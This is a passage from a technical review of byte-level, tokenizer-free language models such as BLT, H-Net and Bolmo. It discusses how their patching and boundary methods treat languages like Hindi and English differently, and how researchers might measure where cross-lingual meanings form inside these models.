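The global rule produces the patches "c", "old " and "water". The letter "o" is easier to guess than "c", but still uncertain enough to start a new patch. The second rule produces "cold " and "water", with no boundary before "o" because the entropy falls there. In English the first letter of a word is usually the hardest to predict, so both rules tend to put boundaries near the beginnings of words.

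In Hindi text, UTF-8 encodes nearly every Devanagari character as the byte E0, then A4 or A5, then a third byte that carries most of the uncertainty. The word पानी consists of the bytes E0 A4 AA, E0 A4 BE, E0 A4 A8 and E0 A5 80. If AA has an entropy of 3.9 bits, A8 has 2.4 and every other byte has less than 2, the global rule starts patches at AA and A8. Both boundaries fall inside a character, and the first two bytes of the word end up in the previous patch. These entropies are invented too, but the pattern follows from the encoding. An entropy rule can therefore find word beginnings in English and still split Hindi text inside characters.

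The same word can also be divided into different patches in different places. Repeated text is easier to predict, so its entropy drops and its patches grow. Pagnoni and colleagues show a multiple-choice question in which one phrase occurs four times. The entropy rule splits the phrase into many patches at first, then includes it in very long ones. To limit this drift in their largest model, they used the rule based on rises in entropy and cleared the small model's context at every new line. For the benchmark tests, they also lowered the threshold from 0.6 to 0.1, which raised scores but required more trunk steps. A researcher who looks for "water" in BLT's trunk therefore can't assume that the word always occupies the same patches, or that the boundaries match those used in training.

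### Hash embeddings, or a vocabulary by another route

BLT's local encoder starts from an embedding for each byte value. To this it adds information about the bytes just before. For each length $n$ from three to eight, the model takes the string of $n$ bytes that ends at the current position, turns it into a row number with a hash function, and looks up that row in a table:

$$\mathbf{e}_i = \mathbf{x}_i + \sum_{n=3}^{8} E_n\big[\text{Hash}(b_{i-n+1}, \dots, b_i)\big]$$

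Here $\mathbf{x}_i$ is the embedding of byte $b_i$ and $E_n$ is the table for strings of length $n$. The model divides the sum by seven, the number of terms. Each of the six tables has 500,000 rows.

At the "r" of "cold water", the six strings are "ter", "ater", "water", " water", "d water" and "ld water". The whole word has an embedding before the first layer, much as it would in a subword model. CANINE uses eight hash functions per character, so two characters almost never share an embedding. BLT uses only one function for each string length, and there are far more possible strings than rows, so many strings share a row. When a common string and a rare one share a row, the row gets most of its training from the common one. In effect, the tables restore something like a vocabulary of frequent byte strings.

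An earlier version of BLT stored embeddings for the 100,000 most frequent byte strings of each length, which is a vocabulary in the ordinary sense. This vocabulary left out rare strings, so Pagnoni and colleagues replaced it with hashed embedding tables.

In the model Pagnoni and colleagues call BLT 1B, the hash tables have three million rows of 1,024 numbers each, or about 3.1 billion parameters. *Bolmo* (Minixhofer, Murray and colleagues, 2025) puts that model's full size at 4.53 billion. Although BLT 1B has no subword vocabulary, it uses about three times as many parameters to look up short strings as it has in its trunk. In the larger BLT 8B, the tables hold about 3.8 billion parameters, fewer than the trunk.

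Eight bytes also cover different amounts of text in different scripts. They hold eight English letters or all four letters of вода, but only two whole Devanagari characters and part of a third. At the end of पानी, the longest string contains the last two characters and two bytes of the vowel sign before them, so no row can stand for the whole word. If the early lookup helps a model form meanings sooner, it helps more with English than with Hindi.

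The hash embedding lookup seems to replace some of the work of layers. Pagnoni and colleagues varied how ten local layers were split between the encoder and the decoder. Without hash embeddings, five encoder layers did better than one (0.843 against 0.850 bits per byte). With them, one encoder layer was best, at 0.822, and five scored 0.844. This is the closest BLT comes to testing the idea that combining pieces uses up depth, and the result is consistent with that idea. But the experiment measured only prediction, and nobody examined which layers assembled the words.

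### Into the trunk and out again

In the 8-billion-parameter BLT, the local encoder has a single transformer layer, in which each byte can attend to the 512 bytes before it. A cross-attention step, in which one set of positions gathers information from another, then pools the bytes into patches. Each patch starts as a vector of the largest values in each dimension across its bytes, then gathers more information from those bytes, weighted by relevance. It cannot use the bytes of other patches at this step, though the states of its own bytes may already contain some information from earlier text.

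The trunk has 32 layers and 6.4 billion parameters, and it treats each patch as a subword model treats a token. The local decoder has six layers. Before each of them, another cross-attention step, in the opposite direction, lets the bytes gather information from the trunk's output. Kallini, Pagnoni and colleagues (2026) specify in *Fast Byte Latent Transformer* that each byte can use the previous patch's output, except for the last byte of a patch, which can use its own patch's output. BLT therefore has the same lag as MEGABYTE while a patch is unfinished.

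The Byte Latent Transformer (BLT) performs about as well as a subword model. Pagnoni and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter BLT and a model with the Llama 3 tokenizer on the same data with equal computation. BLT averaged 61.1% on seven tests of reasoning, knowledge and programming, and the subword model averaged 60.0%. A version of BLT that started its patches after spaces averaged 58.0%, but its patches were longer, so it used less computation per byte.

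### H-Net: boundaries learned with everything else

BLT's training does not update the separate model that sets its boundaries, so it cannot correct any boundaries that work badly for translation or for Hindi. *Dynamic Chunking for End-to-End Hierarchical Sequence Modeling* (Hwang, Wang and Gu, 2025) puts the boundary predictor inside the network and trains it on the same prediction task as the other parts.

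H-Net's encoder has four layers of a type called Mamba-2, which carry a running summary along the text instead of attending to earlier positions. In tests with transformer layers in their place, the model compressed text less well and made worse predictions. The boundary predictor takes the encoder's state $\hat{\mathbf{x}}_t$ at each byte and compares it with the state at the byte before:

$$\mathbf{q}_t = W_q\hat{\mathbf{x}}_t, \quad \mathbf{k}_t = W_k\hat{\mathbf{x}}_t, \qquad p_t = \frac{1}{2}\left(1 - \frac{\mathbf{q}_t \cdot \mathbf{k}_{t-1}}{\lVert\mathbf{q}_t\rVert\,\lVert\mathbf{k}_{t-1}\rVert}\right)$$

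The matrices $W_q$ and $W_k$ are learned, and the fraction is the cosine similarity between the two results. A similarity of 0.8 gives a boundary score $p_t$ of 0.1, and a similarity of −0.6 gives a score of 0.8. The model places a boundary wherever the score is at least 0.5, on the assumption that neighbouring states differ most where one unit of text ends and the next begins.

The model passes only the states at boundaries to the trunk. Each state summarizes the bytes before it, so when a boundary falls on the space after "water", the state at that space can represent the word. The model then copies each of the trunk's outputs to every byte position up to the next boundary, adds the encoder's state for each byte, and passes the result to a local decoder of four more Mamba-2 layers.

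Training such a predictor is difficult because a boundary is a yes-or-no choice. Neural networks learn through gradients, which measure how much the error would change if a weight changed slightly. A slight change to a score of 0.7 leaves the boundary where it is, so the error stays the same and the predictor gets no gradient to learn from. Hwang and colleagues use two techniques to work around this.

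The smoothing step blends the trunk's output for each patch with the blended output of the patches before it:

$$\bar{\mathbf{z}}_j = P_j\,\hat{\mathbf{z}}_j + (1 - P_j)\,\bar{\mathbf{z}}_{j-1}$$

Here $\hat{\mathbf{z}}_j$ is the trunk's output for patch $j$ and $P_j$ is the score of the boundary that created the patch. A score of 1 leaves the output unchanged, while a score of 0.5 mixes it equally with what came before. A small change in the score now changes the model's prediction, so the gradient can reach the boundary predictor. When Hwang and colleagues removed this step, the amount of compression fluctuated greatly during training and the model's predictions got much worse.

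The other device is a straight-through estimator, a standard method for learning discrete choices. The model multiplies each output by its confidence in its boundary decision, which is $p_t$ at a boundary and $1 - p_t$ elsewhere. It rounds this confidence up to 1 when making a prediction, so the multiplication has no effect, but ignores the rounding when computing the gradient. Training therefore pushes the scores towards 0 or 1 wherever a confident decision would have helped.

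Left to itself, the predictor might keep every byte, which would make the trunk very expensive, or hardly any. A ratio loss, an extra penalty during training, discourages both:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{ratio}} = \frac{N}{N-1}\Big((N-1)FG + (1-F)(1-G)\Big)$$

$F$ is the share of bytes at which the model places a boundary, $G$ is the average score, and $N$ is the target number of bytes per patch. With a target of six, the penalty is 1 when $F$ and $G$ are both one sixth, 1.8 when both are one half, and 6 when both are 1, meaning the model places a boundary at every byte. $F$ counts yes-or-no decisions and so has no gradient, but $G$ does. The penalty's weight is only 0.03, so the model can depart from the target if that improves its predictions. With a target of six, H-Net settled at 4.7 to 4.8 bytes per patch, close to the 4.6 bytes per token of GPT-2's tokenizer on the same English text.

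So the researchers choose roughly how many boundaries to have, and training determines where they go. In English, most were at spaces. Hwang and colleagues also trained a two-stage version, in which the patches from one H-Net become the input of a second H-Net inside it. The first stage placed boundaries at spaces and after the first few letters of a word. The second often joined words that belong together, like "the backbone" and "such as". When the researchers deleted the spaces, the model still often divided the text between words.

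On English text, the single-stage H-Net's learned boundaries were no better than boundaries placed at spaces. At the larger of two model sizes, it scored 0.728 bits per byte (lower is better), compared with 0.726 for the same network with boundaries at spaces and 0.730 for a subword model using equal computation. The two-stage version did better, at 0.715. Learned boundaries should help more in languages written without spaces. In a two-stage H-Net trained on Chinese, the final patches averaged 5.8 bytes, or nearly two characters, while the Llama 3 tokenizer averaged 3.6 bytes per token on the same text.

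### Bolmo: converting a subword model to bytes

Training a model from scratch takes a lot of compute, and the best subword models have been trained on far more text and refined far more than any byte model. Byteification starts with a trained subword model and replaces the parts that read and write tokens. Pagnoni and colleagues tried a simple form of it, starting BLT's trunk from the weights of Llama 3.1. The resulting model kept most of Llama 3.1's general knowledge as measured by MMLU, scoring 63.7% compared with 66.3% for Llama 3.1 and 25.2% for a BLT trained from scratch on the same amount of text.

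Minixhofer and colleagues built Bolmo for this purpose. Bolmo 7B keeps the trunk of Olmo 3 7B, an open subword model, and surrounds it with a one-layer local encoder and a four-layer local decoder, both recurrent. Its boundary predictor uses H-Net's cosine formula with one change. It decides whether a patch ends at a given byte by comparing that byte's state with the next byte's state.

Bolmo needs this lookahead because tokenizers also look ahead. Minixhofer and colleagues give the example of "flowerbed". It makes sense to place a boundary after "flower", but a predictor given only "flower" would have to make the same decision in "flowers". BLT and H-Net have this limit because a model that is generating text doesn't yet have the next byte. Bolmo uses lookahead only for text it has been given. During generation, its decoder chooses among 512 symbols, two for each byte value, and one of each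 pair also marks the end of a patch.

Looking one byte ahead gives less information in Hindi than in English. In English the next byte is a whole character, but in Hindi it is usually E0, whether the next character is a vowel sign that completes the current syllable or a consonant that begins a new one. Kim (2026) proves in *The Right Byte First* that a boundary predictor that sees only one byte ahead must make the same decision in both cases when the preceding text is identical, however much it is trained.

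The conversion has two stages. In the first, on 9.8 billion tokens of text, the trunk stays frozen and only the new parts learn. They have three things to imitate:

- The boundary predictor learns to place boundaries where the original tokenizer does. It quickly reaches more than 99% accuracy.
- The local encoder learns to supply patches that affect the trunk as the original token embeddings did. Minixhofer and colleagues send both through the first four trunk layers and penalize the difference between the results. This worked much better than comparing the embeddings directly.
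- The local decoder learns to give each patch the probability that the subword model gave the token. For "water", the probabilities of its five bytes, with the end mark on the last, should multiply to the original probability of the token "water".

The decoder also trains on ordinary next-byte prediction. The second stage trains all the weights, including the trunk's, on 39.3 billion tokens. It keeps only next-byte prediction and the boundary target, which counts four times as much in the loss.

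At the end of the first stage of this procedure, the trunk still has the subword model's weights, and by its fourth layer its hidden states are close to the originals. A concept that appeared in layer 12 of the original model should therefore still appear in layer 12. Only the second stage can move it, and that stage takes less than 1% of a normal training run. If a Hindi meaning forms late in such a model, the delay could easily be left over from the original model's tokenizer.

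Bolmo 7B scores fairly close to Olmo 3 on most tests, such as multiple-choice science questions (65.5% against 66.3%), but it is further behind in mathematics (48.9% against 55.3%). It does much better on questions about spelling and characters (75.1% against 56.0%), partly because its training data included such exercises.

### How the old tokenizer survives

The same recipe converted the multilingual Qwen3-8B-Base into Bwen-8B. Kim examined the released Bwen-8B and identified three ways the original model's tokenizer still affects it.

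The most superficial is input normalization. Unicode can store "é" as one character or as an "e" followed by an accent. The software that prepares text for Bwen still runs the parent's tokenizer, which converts such pairs to the single character. The software then joins the tokens' bytes back together, which removes the token boundaries but doesn't undo the conversion. The conversion leaves most text unchanged.

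Suffix embeddings matter more. At every byte, the model finds the longest entry in the parent's vocabulary that ends there and adds that entry's embedding to the byte's own. These embeddings serve the same purpose as BLT's hash embeddings but use a real subword vocabulary, and in Bwen they make up 621 million parameters. With the invented tokenizer from the earlier table of words for water, the last byte of "water" would receive the embedding of the whole word, while the last byte of पानी would receive only that of its final vowel sign, because that is the longest entry ending there. A language that the tokenizer split badly therefore gets little from this lookup, even though the model now reads bytes. Minixhofer and colleagues say that a larger local encoder could generally replace these embeddings without loss, so byteification does not depend on them.

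The remaining route is boundary supervision, which trains the predictor to copy the tokenizer's boundaries. Kim found that Bwen keeps at least 97% of its parent's boundaries in each of 18 heavily fragmented languages. The routes also interact, because the boundary predictor evidently relies on the suffix embeddings. When Kim removed them without retraining, the number of patches fell by almost half.

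In the second stage, Minixhofer and colleagues can slightly reduce this dependence on the tokenizer by removing some of its cuts from the target, so that the model learns longer patches and runs faster. The remaining cuts still come from the tokenizer, so this could join fragments of a Hindi word but could not move a badly placed boundary.

### Passing unfinished patches through the trunk

Two 2026 methods keep the patch boundaries the same but change when the trunk runs. Zheng and colleagues developed Scratchpad Patching, the method of temporary updates that improved the poor results of fixed patches on English tests. It applies BLT's entropy formula to a next-byte prediction made from the local encoder's states, so it needs no separate model. Where the entropy exceeds a threshold, the model pools the bytes of the patch so far into a temporary vector, called a scratchpad, and sends it through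 every layer of the trunk. The following bytes use that output until the next scratchpad or the end of the patch.

A scratchpad can attend to earlier finished patches but not to other scratchpads, so each pass starts again from the bytes. If "water" lies within one patch, the trunk might process "w" and "wat" before the whole word, and only the state for the whole word remains available to later patches. This gives researchers more states to choose from when probing the model. The scratchpad for "wat" resembles the state of an unfinished word in a subword model, and a probe applied there could miss a meaning that appears once the patch is complete.

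The method also tests how much the choice of boundaries matters. Zheng and colleagues rebuilt four kinds of patching in one architecture. On the same English benchmarks, scratchpads raised the average score from 53.2% to 55.3% for entropy boundaries and from 54.5% to 56.2% for boundaries at spaces. The average for H-Net's learned boundaries barely changed (55.4% to 55.5%). Fixed four-byte patches with scratchpads did as well as any of these. The added passes increased training computation by 41% to 74%. When the researchers equalized that computation, scratchpads still matched or improved the results of three kinds of patching but worsened H-Net's. The delay therefore lowers scores even where boundaries follow the text, at least for boundaries set by entropy or spaces.

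Fast BLT, by Kallini and colleagues, speeds up generation by having the local decoder draft several bytes at a time, so the encoder and the trunk run less often.

### Three meanings of "tokenizer-free"

Researchers apply the term "tokenizer-free" to all of these models, although Minixhofer and colleagues point out that UTF-8 is itself a tokenizer, with a vocabulary of 256 bytes. Haltiuk (2026), in *Disentangling Language Modeling and Boundaries*, separates the bytes a model reads and writes from the places where it divides them, and argues that developers could change either one without much effect on the other. For the question of fragmentation, it helps to separate three properties:

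- **No vocabulary:** the model stores no embeddings for strings longer than a character.
- **No fixed boundaries:** the divisions depend on the text and can vary with context, instead of following a set count.
- **No inherited boundaries:** the model did not learn its divisions from a subword tokenizer.

| Model | No vocabulary | No fixed boundaries | No inherited boundaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| ByT5 | Yes | No patches to divide | Yes |
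| CANINE-C | Yes | No: every four characters | Yes |
| MEGABYTE | Yes | No: every eight bytes | Yes |
| BLT | In part: hashed byte strings | Yes | Yes |
| H-Net | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Bolmo and Bwen-8B | No: the parent's entries | Yes, but trained to copy the parent | No |

Among the models with patches, only H-Net has all three properties, which would make it the best model for studying concept sharing without a tokenizer. But Hwang and colleagues trained separate H-Nets on English, Chinese and program code, so none of them was built to share concepts between languages. Bwen-8B comes from a strong multilingual model, but it keeps that model's vocabulary and nearly all of its boundaries. Because it retains the parts of the tokenizer that matter here, late formation of Hindi meanings in Bwen wouldn't be evidence that removing the tokenizer fails to help.

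## Three views of what removing the vocabulary should do

Suppose Hindi meanings form later than English ones in a subword model, and a researcher trains a second model that reads bytes. The published arguments support three expectations. The gap between Hindi and English might close, if the vocabulary caused it. It might return in another form, because bytes and patches also favour some scripts. Or it might stay much the same, if it came from script, training data and the distance between the languages. Each explanation could account for part of the gap.

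### View one: the vocabulary causes the gap

This view assumes that a network must combine the pieces of a word before it can represent the word's meaning, that combining more pieces takes more layers, and that the number of pieces depends on the vocabulary, which developers build mostly from English text. If all three assumptions hold, a model without that vocabulary should form the meaning of पानी at about the same depth as the meaning of "water".

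Reading single bytes does not by itself make words in different languages equally fragmented, since पानी still has twelve bytes and "water" has five. The argument that removing the vocabulary should help concept sharing is strongest for a model whose trunk receives one vector per word, such as the Hierarchical Autoregressive Transformer (HAT) from the German company Aleph Alpha. HAT divides text into words by a rule from the Unicode standard, and a small encoder turns the bytes of each word into one vector. Each word therefore takes up one position in the trunk, regardless of its length or how rare its language is.

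Developers of tokenizer-free models argue mainly that tokenization treats languages unfairly. Aleph Alpha writes in *Introducing TFree-HAT 7B* that tokenization "often favors English", that other languages "get chopped into many tiny parts", and that this "hurts learning and generation quality". Pagnoni and colleagues list "multilingual inequity" among the shortcomings of tokens, and Clark and colleagues object that subword methods are "not equally suited to all languages". Xue and colleagues argue that byte models can process any language "out of the box".

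These claims about efficiency, coverage and quality are weaker than a claim about depth. Aleph Alpha's *T-Free*, for example, describes teaching Finnish to a HAT model trained only on English. This took less than 3% of the original training budget, and the trunk then needed about a third as many positions for Finnish text as a subword model built for English. The model would have this advantage whether Finnish meanings formed in layer 5 or layer 25. Hwang and colleagues report that H-Net gains more over subword models in Chinese than in English, but they measured predictions and test scores, not depth. View one therefore takes the fairness argument further than the developers do.

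### View two: bytes and patches move the gap elsewhere

People who hold this view can accept that extra pieces use up layers, but they deny that removing the vocabulary gives every language the same number of pieces. In *MAGNET*, Ahia, Kumar and colleagues (2024) give the example of "Fellow wrestlers also paid tribute to Luna", which takes 43 bytes in English and 148 in Telugu, a language of southern India. With patches of a fixed length, the Telugu sentence is split into more than three times as many patches as the English one.

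A learned boundary predictor does not help if training pushes it towards the same average patch length in every language. Ahia and colleagues estimate that a word averages about 5 bytes in English, 10 in Russian and 20 in Telugu. A predictor with a target of 5 bytes would keep a typical English word in one patch but split a typical Telugu word into four, much as a subword tokenizer might. Ahia and colleagues address this by giving each script its own predictor and target length.

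The training data can also affect where the boundaries fall. The small model that sets BLT's boundaries is trained on the same mix of text as BLT. In a language that is rare in this mix, more bytes should be hard to predict, so a global entropy threshold would produce more boundaries. *ByteSpan* (2025), which uses a similar signal to build a subword vocabulary, reports difficulty with writing systems that are rare in the data. Converted models can inherit the problem, since Bwen-8B, by Kim's measurements, keeps nearly all of its parent's boundaries.

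Developers concede part of this. Minixhofer and colleagues call the UTF-8 byte "highly Latin-centric" and consider it unclear how far patches can compensate. Haltiuk concedes this too but argues that, with patching, the small local encoder handles much of the extra processing. If that encoder finishes assembling a long Hindi word, the trunk doesn't need to use any of its layers to combine the extra bytes.

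Longer sequences may also do little harm in some scripts. Jang, Arnett and Blevins (2026), in *When does text encoding matter for language modeling?*, trained small models on the same text in encodings of very different lengths. Shorter encodings improved predictions in Chinese and Korean but made little difference in Georgian and Tamil, even when the lengths differed sevenfold or eightfold. All four scripts take three bytes per character in UTF-8, so bytes per character alone can't determine which languages are harmed by longer sequences.

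### View three: the middle layers share meanings anyway

On this view, fragmentation is a problem only for the first few layers, which assemble the fragments into words. The middle layers then represent meanings in a form that depends little on how the tokenizer cut the words. The remaining differences between languages in those layers come from their scripts, the amount of training text and how closely the languages are related, and removing the vocabulary changes none of these.

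The best support for this view comes from subword models. Brinkmann and colleagues found shared grammatical features in the middle layer of a model trained mostly on English. Von Rad and colleagues varied the tokenizer of otherwise identical 16-layer models and found high alignment from layer 9 onwards with both a poor tokenizer and a good one. The tokenizer also made almost no difference to cross-lingual transfer, which is the gain in one language from training on another. Transfer stayed weaker between languages in different scripts, and von Rad and colleagues conclude that this effect, known as the script barrier, is "not merely a tokenizer artifact".

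A shared script could help a model connect languages, even when the model reads bytes. English, German and French all spell "Paris" with the same five bytes, which a model can use to match the surrounding sentences. A word in Devanagari shares no bytes with an English word, because UTF-8 encodes English letters as single bytes below 128 and Devanagari characters using only bytes of 128 or above.

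The same experiment also gives view one some support, because better tokenizers clearly raised alignment in the first half of the network. Applying any of these results to byte models is an inference, since neither study tested one.

### One plot, three predictions

A researcher could compare the three views by plotting each language's MEXA score against layer depth, expressed as a share of the model's total depth. The MEXA score is the share of sentences that a layer matches correctly with their English translations. A language's depth of emergence is the point where its curve first reaches 0.90. One panel would show a subword model, and the other would show a byte model trained on the same text.

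The choice of languages matters because they differ in script and in how much text is available. German is close to English and has plenty of text. Russian and Hindi use non-Latin scripts, which take two bytes per character for Russian and three for Hindi. Maltese has little text, and mT5's tokenizer splits it into short tokens averaging 2.5 bytes, but most of its Latin letters take one byte. The depths below are invented, and the byte model uses fixed-length patches.

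| Language paired with English | Subword model | Byte model if the vocabulary causes the gap (view one) | Byte model if bytes move the gap (view two) | Byte model if script, data and distance cause the gap (view three) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German | 40% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Russian | 47% | 50% | 58% | 57% |
| Maltese | 55% | 51% | 51% | 65% |
| Hindi | 60% | 51% | 65% | 70% |

German emerges later in every byte column because English is now also split into more pieces, and a layer can match two sentences only after the model has combined the pieces of each. Every pair includes English, so this delay shifts all the curves together. The predictions are therefore about the gaps between languages.

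If the vocabulary is responsible, the 20-point gap between German and Hindi almost disappears. In these figures, German loses ten points and Hindi gains nine, so the languages would become more equal without necessarily benefiting much. If switching to bytes moves the gap, Maltese catches up with German, while Russian and Hindi lag according to how many bytes their text takes. If script, data and distance are responsible, every gap stays the same size. This third view also implies that all four curves reach a high score by the middle layers or soon after in both panels, and that any shortfall affects the same languages in each.

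Maltese is a useful test between views two and three only if patches have a fixed length. If an entropy rule sets the patch boundaries, scarce data could also give Maltese shorter patches, and its curve would be late under either view. A better test would change the boundaries but keep the data the same, for instance by retraining the same model with longer patches for Hindi. Hindi's curve should then move earlier if bytes and patches are the cause, and stay where it was if they aren't.

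### What a fair comparison holds constant

To attribute a change in the plot to the vocabulary, a researcher would want both models trained on the same text, with the same number of parameters, training compute and depth. Training one on a billion tokens and the other on a billion bytes would not match the text, because a billion tokens contain about four times as much of it.

Content, parameters and compute depend on one another. Leaving aside the cost of attention over long sequences, training compute $C$ grows with the number of parameters in the layers, $N$, and the number of positions they process. If the text has $S$ bytes and each position covers $b$ bytes, then

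$$C \propto \frac{N S}{b}$$

In a subword model $b$ is about 4, and in a byte model without patches it is 1, so the byte model needs about four times as much compute for the same text and layers. The researcher can equalize compute by cutting the byte model's text to a quarter, or by cutting its parameters to a quarter by halving the width of every layer. The two models then differ in either text or parameters. Patches can bring $b$ back to about 4, which lets the trunk match a subword model in every respect, but the local encoder and decoder add their own parameters, compute and layers.

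Jang and colleagues chose to match content because equal compute would have let the models with shorter encodings read more text. Other comparisons have given up something else:

| Comparison | Content | Parameters | Training compute | Depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jang and colleagues: Tamil in UTF-8 and in characters | Equal | Nearly equal | About 2.5 times as much for UTF-8 | Equal |
| Von Rad and colleagues: good and poor tokenizers | More with a good tokenizer | Equal | Equal | Equal |
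| Xue and colleagues: ByT5 and mT5 | About a quarter as much for ByT5 | Equal in total | 1.13 to 1.25 times as much for ByT5 | Equal in total, but ByT5 has a deeper encoder |
| Pagnoni and colleagues: BLT and a subword model, 8 billion parameters | Equal | BLT adds hash tables | Equal | BLT adds seven local layers |

Even the figures in the compute column depend on how researchers count operations. Minixhofer and colleagues point out that one popular formula counts an embedding lookup as a full matrix multiplication. This overstated the compute for Hwang and colleagues' subword baseline by up to about 25%.

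Equal totals can also hide differences between languages. Qwen3's tokenizer produces more than four times as many tokens for Hindi as for English when the content is the same, so the model also uses more than four times as much computation on Hindi. In a byte model without patches, the ratio is 2.4. If the extra computation helps, as Xue and colleagues suspect, Hindi loses some of that benefit in the switch to bytes. Similarly, a model trained on equal numbers of bytes in both languages gets only 42% as much content in Hindi as in English.

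To study where concepts form, it makes most sense to match the content in each language and the depth of the main stack, then report the difference in compute. It also helps to compare the gaps between languages within each model, because an overall compute advantage should move all the curves in roughly the same direction.

### Where to read a model without tokens

To draw the plot, a researcher has to turn each sentence's hidden states into one vector, and there are several ways to do this with a byte model. In a subword model that reads from left to right, researchers usually take a word's hidden state from its last token, where the model has received the whole word. The equivalent in a byte model is the last byte, but at the "r" of "water", the word could still turn into "waterfall", and the hidden state may mostly concern which byte comes next. A space after the word would show that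 it is complete, but Thai and Chinese don't put spaces between words.

Averaging over all positions, as MEXA does, avoids having to choose one but introduces a bias. In a left-to-right model, only the state at a word's last byte can reflect the whole word. That is one of five states in "water" but one of twelve in पानी. Averaging over bytes therefore dilutes the whole-word state more in Hindi than in English, and could make Hindi meanings appear late even if both form in the same layer. MEXA gives later positions more weight, but in a long sentence the first and last bytes of a word get almost the same weight. ByT5's encoder has less of this problem because every position can use information from the whole word.

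In a model with patches, the trunk is the natural place to look because it does most of the processing, but one patch can contain half a word in Hindi and two words in Chinese. Reading the byte states after the trunk doesn't solve this, because all but the last byte of a patch still depend on the previous patch, a lag that Zheng and colleagues describe. CANINE has character states on both sides of its main stack. Clark and colleagues expect these to differ, with the first character layer building word-like units and the last extracting meaning in context.

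A researcher can guard against these effects by reading every model at the same points in the text, such as the ends of words, and then repeating the measurement with averages. If a gap between languages appears with only one method, the method probably caused it.

A more basic limitation of the logit lens is that a byte model's output table holds only single bytes. For the capital of France, it could show at most "P", which also begins "Peru" and "Prague". In Hindi it would show even less, because nearly every word starts with the byte E0. *RomanLens* (2025) tracks a word of several tokens by adding up the probabilities of all the tokens that could begin it or one of its synonyms. With bytes, each word has only one possible first byte, so adding up probabilities helps little. A researcher could instead supply the first few bytes and look at the prediction for the next, but after "Pari" the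 model can predict the "s" from spelling alone.

The trunk of a patch model has no output table. Its vectors become text only through the local decoder, which also receives the encoder's byte states. To read a middle layer of the trunk, a researcher would have to pass its states to a decoder trained only on the last layer's states. Even if the decoder produced the right word, the byte states might have supplied it. One check would be to substitute trunk states from an unrelated sentence and see whether the word still appears, which would show that it did not come from the original trunk states.

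Bolmo's trunk states may be readable without its decoder. After the first stage of conversion, the trunk still has Olmo 3's weights, so Olmo 3's output table should still map its states to whole tokens. The table may remain usable after the second stage, which is short. But it contains only the old vocabulary, so it has no entries for words that the old tokenizer always split, which are the words most affected by fragmentation. Probes and translation retrieval are more practical for comparing languages in byte models because they need neither an output table nor a decoder.

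## Do bytes and learned patches treat languages equally?

The first two views disagree about how many units a model needs for different languages. If a model without a subword vocabulary still needs several times as many units for Hindi as for English, it has not removed fragmentation. If Hindi meanings then emerged late in that model, this would be weak evidence that the vocabulary isn't to blame. Researchers can count units without access to hidden states, so the evidence on this point is better than on most of the others.

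### Byte lengths of the same text

Petrov, La Malfa and colleagues (2023), in *Language Model Tokenizers Introduce Unfairness Between Languages*, compared text lengths on FLORES-200, a collection of about 2,000 Wikipedia sentences with human translations in 200 languages. They divided each language's number of units by the English number. For bytes, this ratio is the byte premium:

| Language | GPT-4 tokens | mT5 tokens | UTF-8 bytes (ByT5) | Characters (CANINE) |
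|---|---|---|---|---|
| Italian | 1.64 | 1.34 | 1.19 | 1.18 |
| Bulgarian | 2.64 | 1.28 | 1.89 | 1.04 |
| Standard Arabic | 3.04 | 1.35 | 1.60 | 0.88 |
| Japanese | 2.30 | 0.90 | 1.27 | 0.44 |
| Chinese (simplified) | 1.91 | 0.92 | 0.93 | 0.34 |
| Shan | 15.05 | 3.28 | 3.94 | 1.42 |

Shan, a language of Myanmar, has the highest byte premium that Petrov and colleagues found. One of its words for "you" is written with four characters, a consonant and three attached signs. Each character takes three bytes, so the word takes 12 bytes, compared with three for the English word. Chinese characters also take three bytes each, but a Chinese sentence needs only about a third as many characters as an English one.

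Petrov and colleagues write that byte-level text is more than four times as long in Burmese or Tibetan as in Chinese. Their figures support this for Burmese compared with Cantonese (3.51 against 0.87). For the other pairings of Burmese or Tibetan with Cantonese or simplified Chinese, the ratio is between 3.6 and 3.8.

Which languages gain from bytes depends on the tokenizer being replaced. Replacing GPT-4's tokenizer with bytes moves every language in the table closer to English. Replacing mT5's moves Italian closer, hardly changes Chinese and moves the other four further away. mT5's vocabulary is large enough to hold many whole Bulgarian and Japanese words, which a byte model splits into bytes.

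The same split appears with a newer tokenizer. Kim counted Qwen3 tokens and UTF-8 bytes in 1,012 FLORES-200 sentences. Odia needs 9.7 times as many tokens as English but only 2.7 times as many bytes, and the ratio for Hindi falls from 4.4 in tokens to 2.6 in bytes. The ratio rises from 2.5 to 2.8 for Thai and from 1.8 to 2.0 for Russian. (Arnett, Chang and Bergen's byte premiums for Hindi and Russian, 2.37 and 1.82, are slightly lower because they come from other texts.) Switching to bytes therefore helps the languages that a tokenizer serves worst but can hurt those it serves fairly well.

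Much of the levelling comes from making English sequences longer. In Kim's counts, the English sentences grow nearly fivefold, from 27,621 tokens to 132,096 bytes, while the Odia sentences grow by only about a third.

Most recent byte models group bytes into patches, so the trunk's workload also depends on patch length. If $BP_L$ is the byte premium of language $L$ relative to English, and $p_L$ and $p_{en}$ are the average numbers of bytes per patch in the two languages, then

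$$\text{patch premium of } L = BP_L \times \frac{p_{en}}{p_L}$$

With fixed patches, $p_L$ equals $p_{en}$, so the patch premium equals the byte premium. For Hindi to need no more patches than English, its patches would have to contain about two and a half times as many bytes as English patches.

### A boundary the next byte does not reveal

A model must recognize where Hindi's written characters end to make longer patches without splitting them. UTF-8 makes this harder in Hindi than in English. Unicode calls a consonant together with its vowel sign a grapheme cluster. The word कि ("that") is one cluster, made of the letter क and a vowel sign. The word कम ("less") is two clusters, because म is a new letter. A predictor that marks every cluster must therefore place a boundary after क in कम but not in कि.

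| | कि | कम |
|---|---|---|
| Boundary after क? | No | Yes |
| Next character in UTF-8 | E0 A4 BF | E0 A4 AE |
| Next character in UTF-16, low byte first | 3F 09 | 2E 09 |
| Next character in UTF-16, high byte first | 09 3F | 09 2E |

Bolmo's boundary predictor reads only one byte ahead, so it gets E0 after c in both cases and cannot distinguish them. This is because of how UTF-8 encodes characters. Eight of the 24 bits in a three-byte character only mark the sequence's length and continuation. The first byte carries just the top four bits of the code point, which are identical for every character from 2,048 to 4,095, a range that includes Devanagari, Tamil, Thai and Tibetan. The second byte is also the same here, so a predictor would need to read all three.

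UTF-16 stores each of these characters in two bytes and can put the more informative byte first. In an October 2026 study, Kim used a mixed encoding called UBE. It keeps UTF-8 for characters that take one or two bytes in UTF-8 and uses UTF-16, with the low byte first, for longer ones. The byte after क is then 3F or 2E, so the predictor can distinguish the two words.

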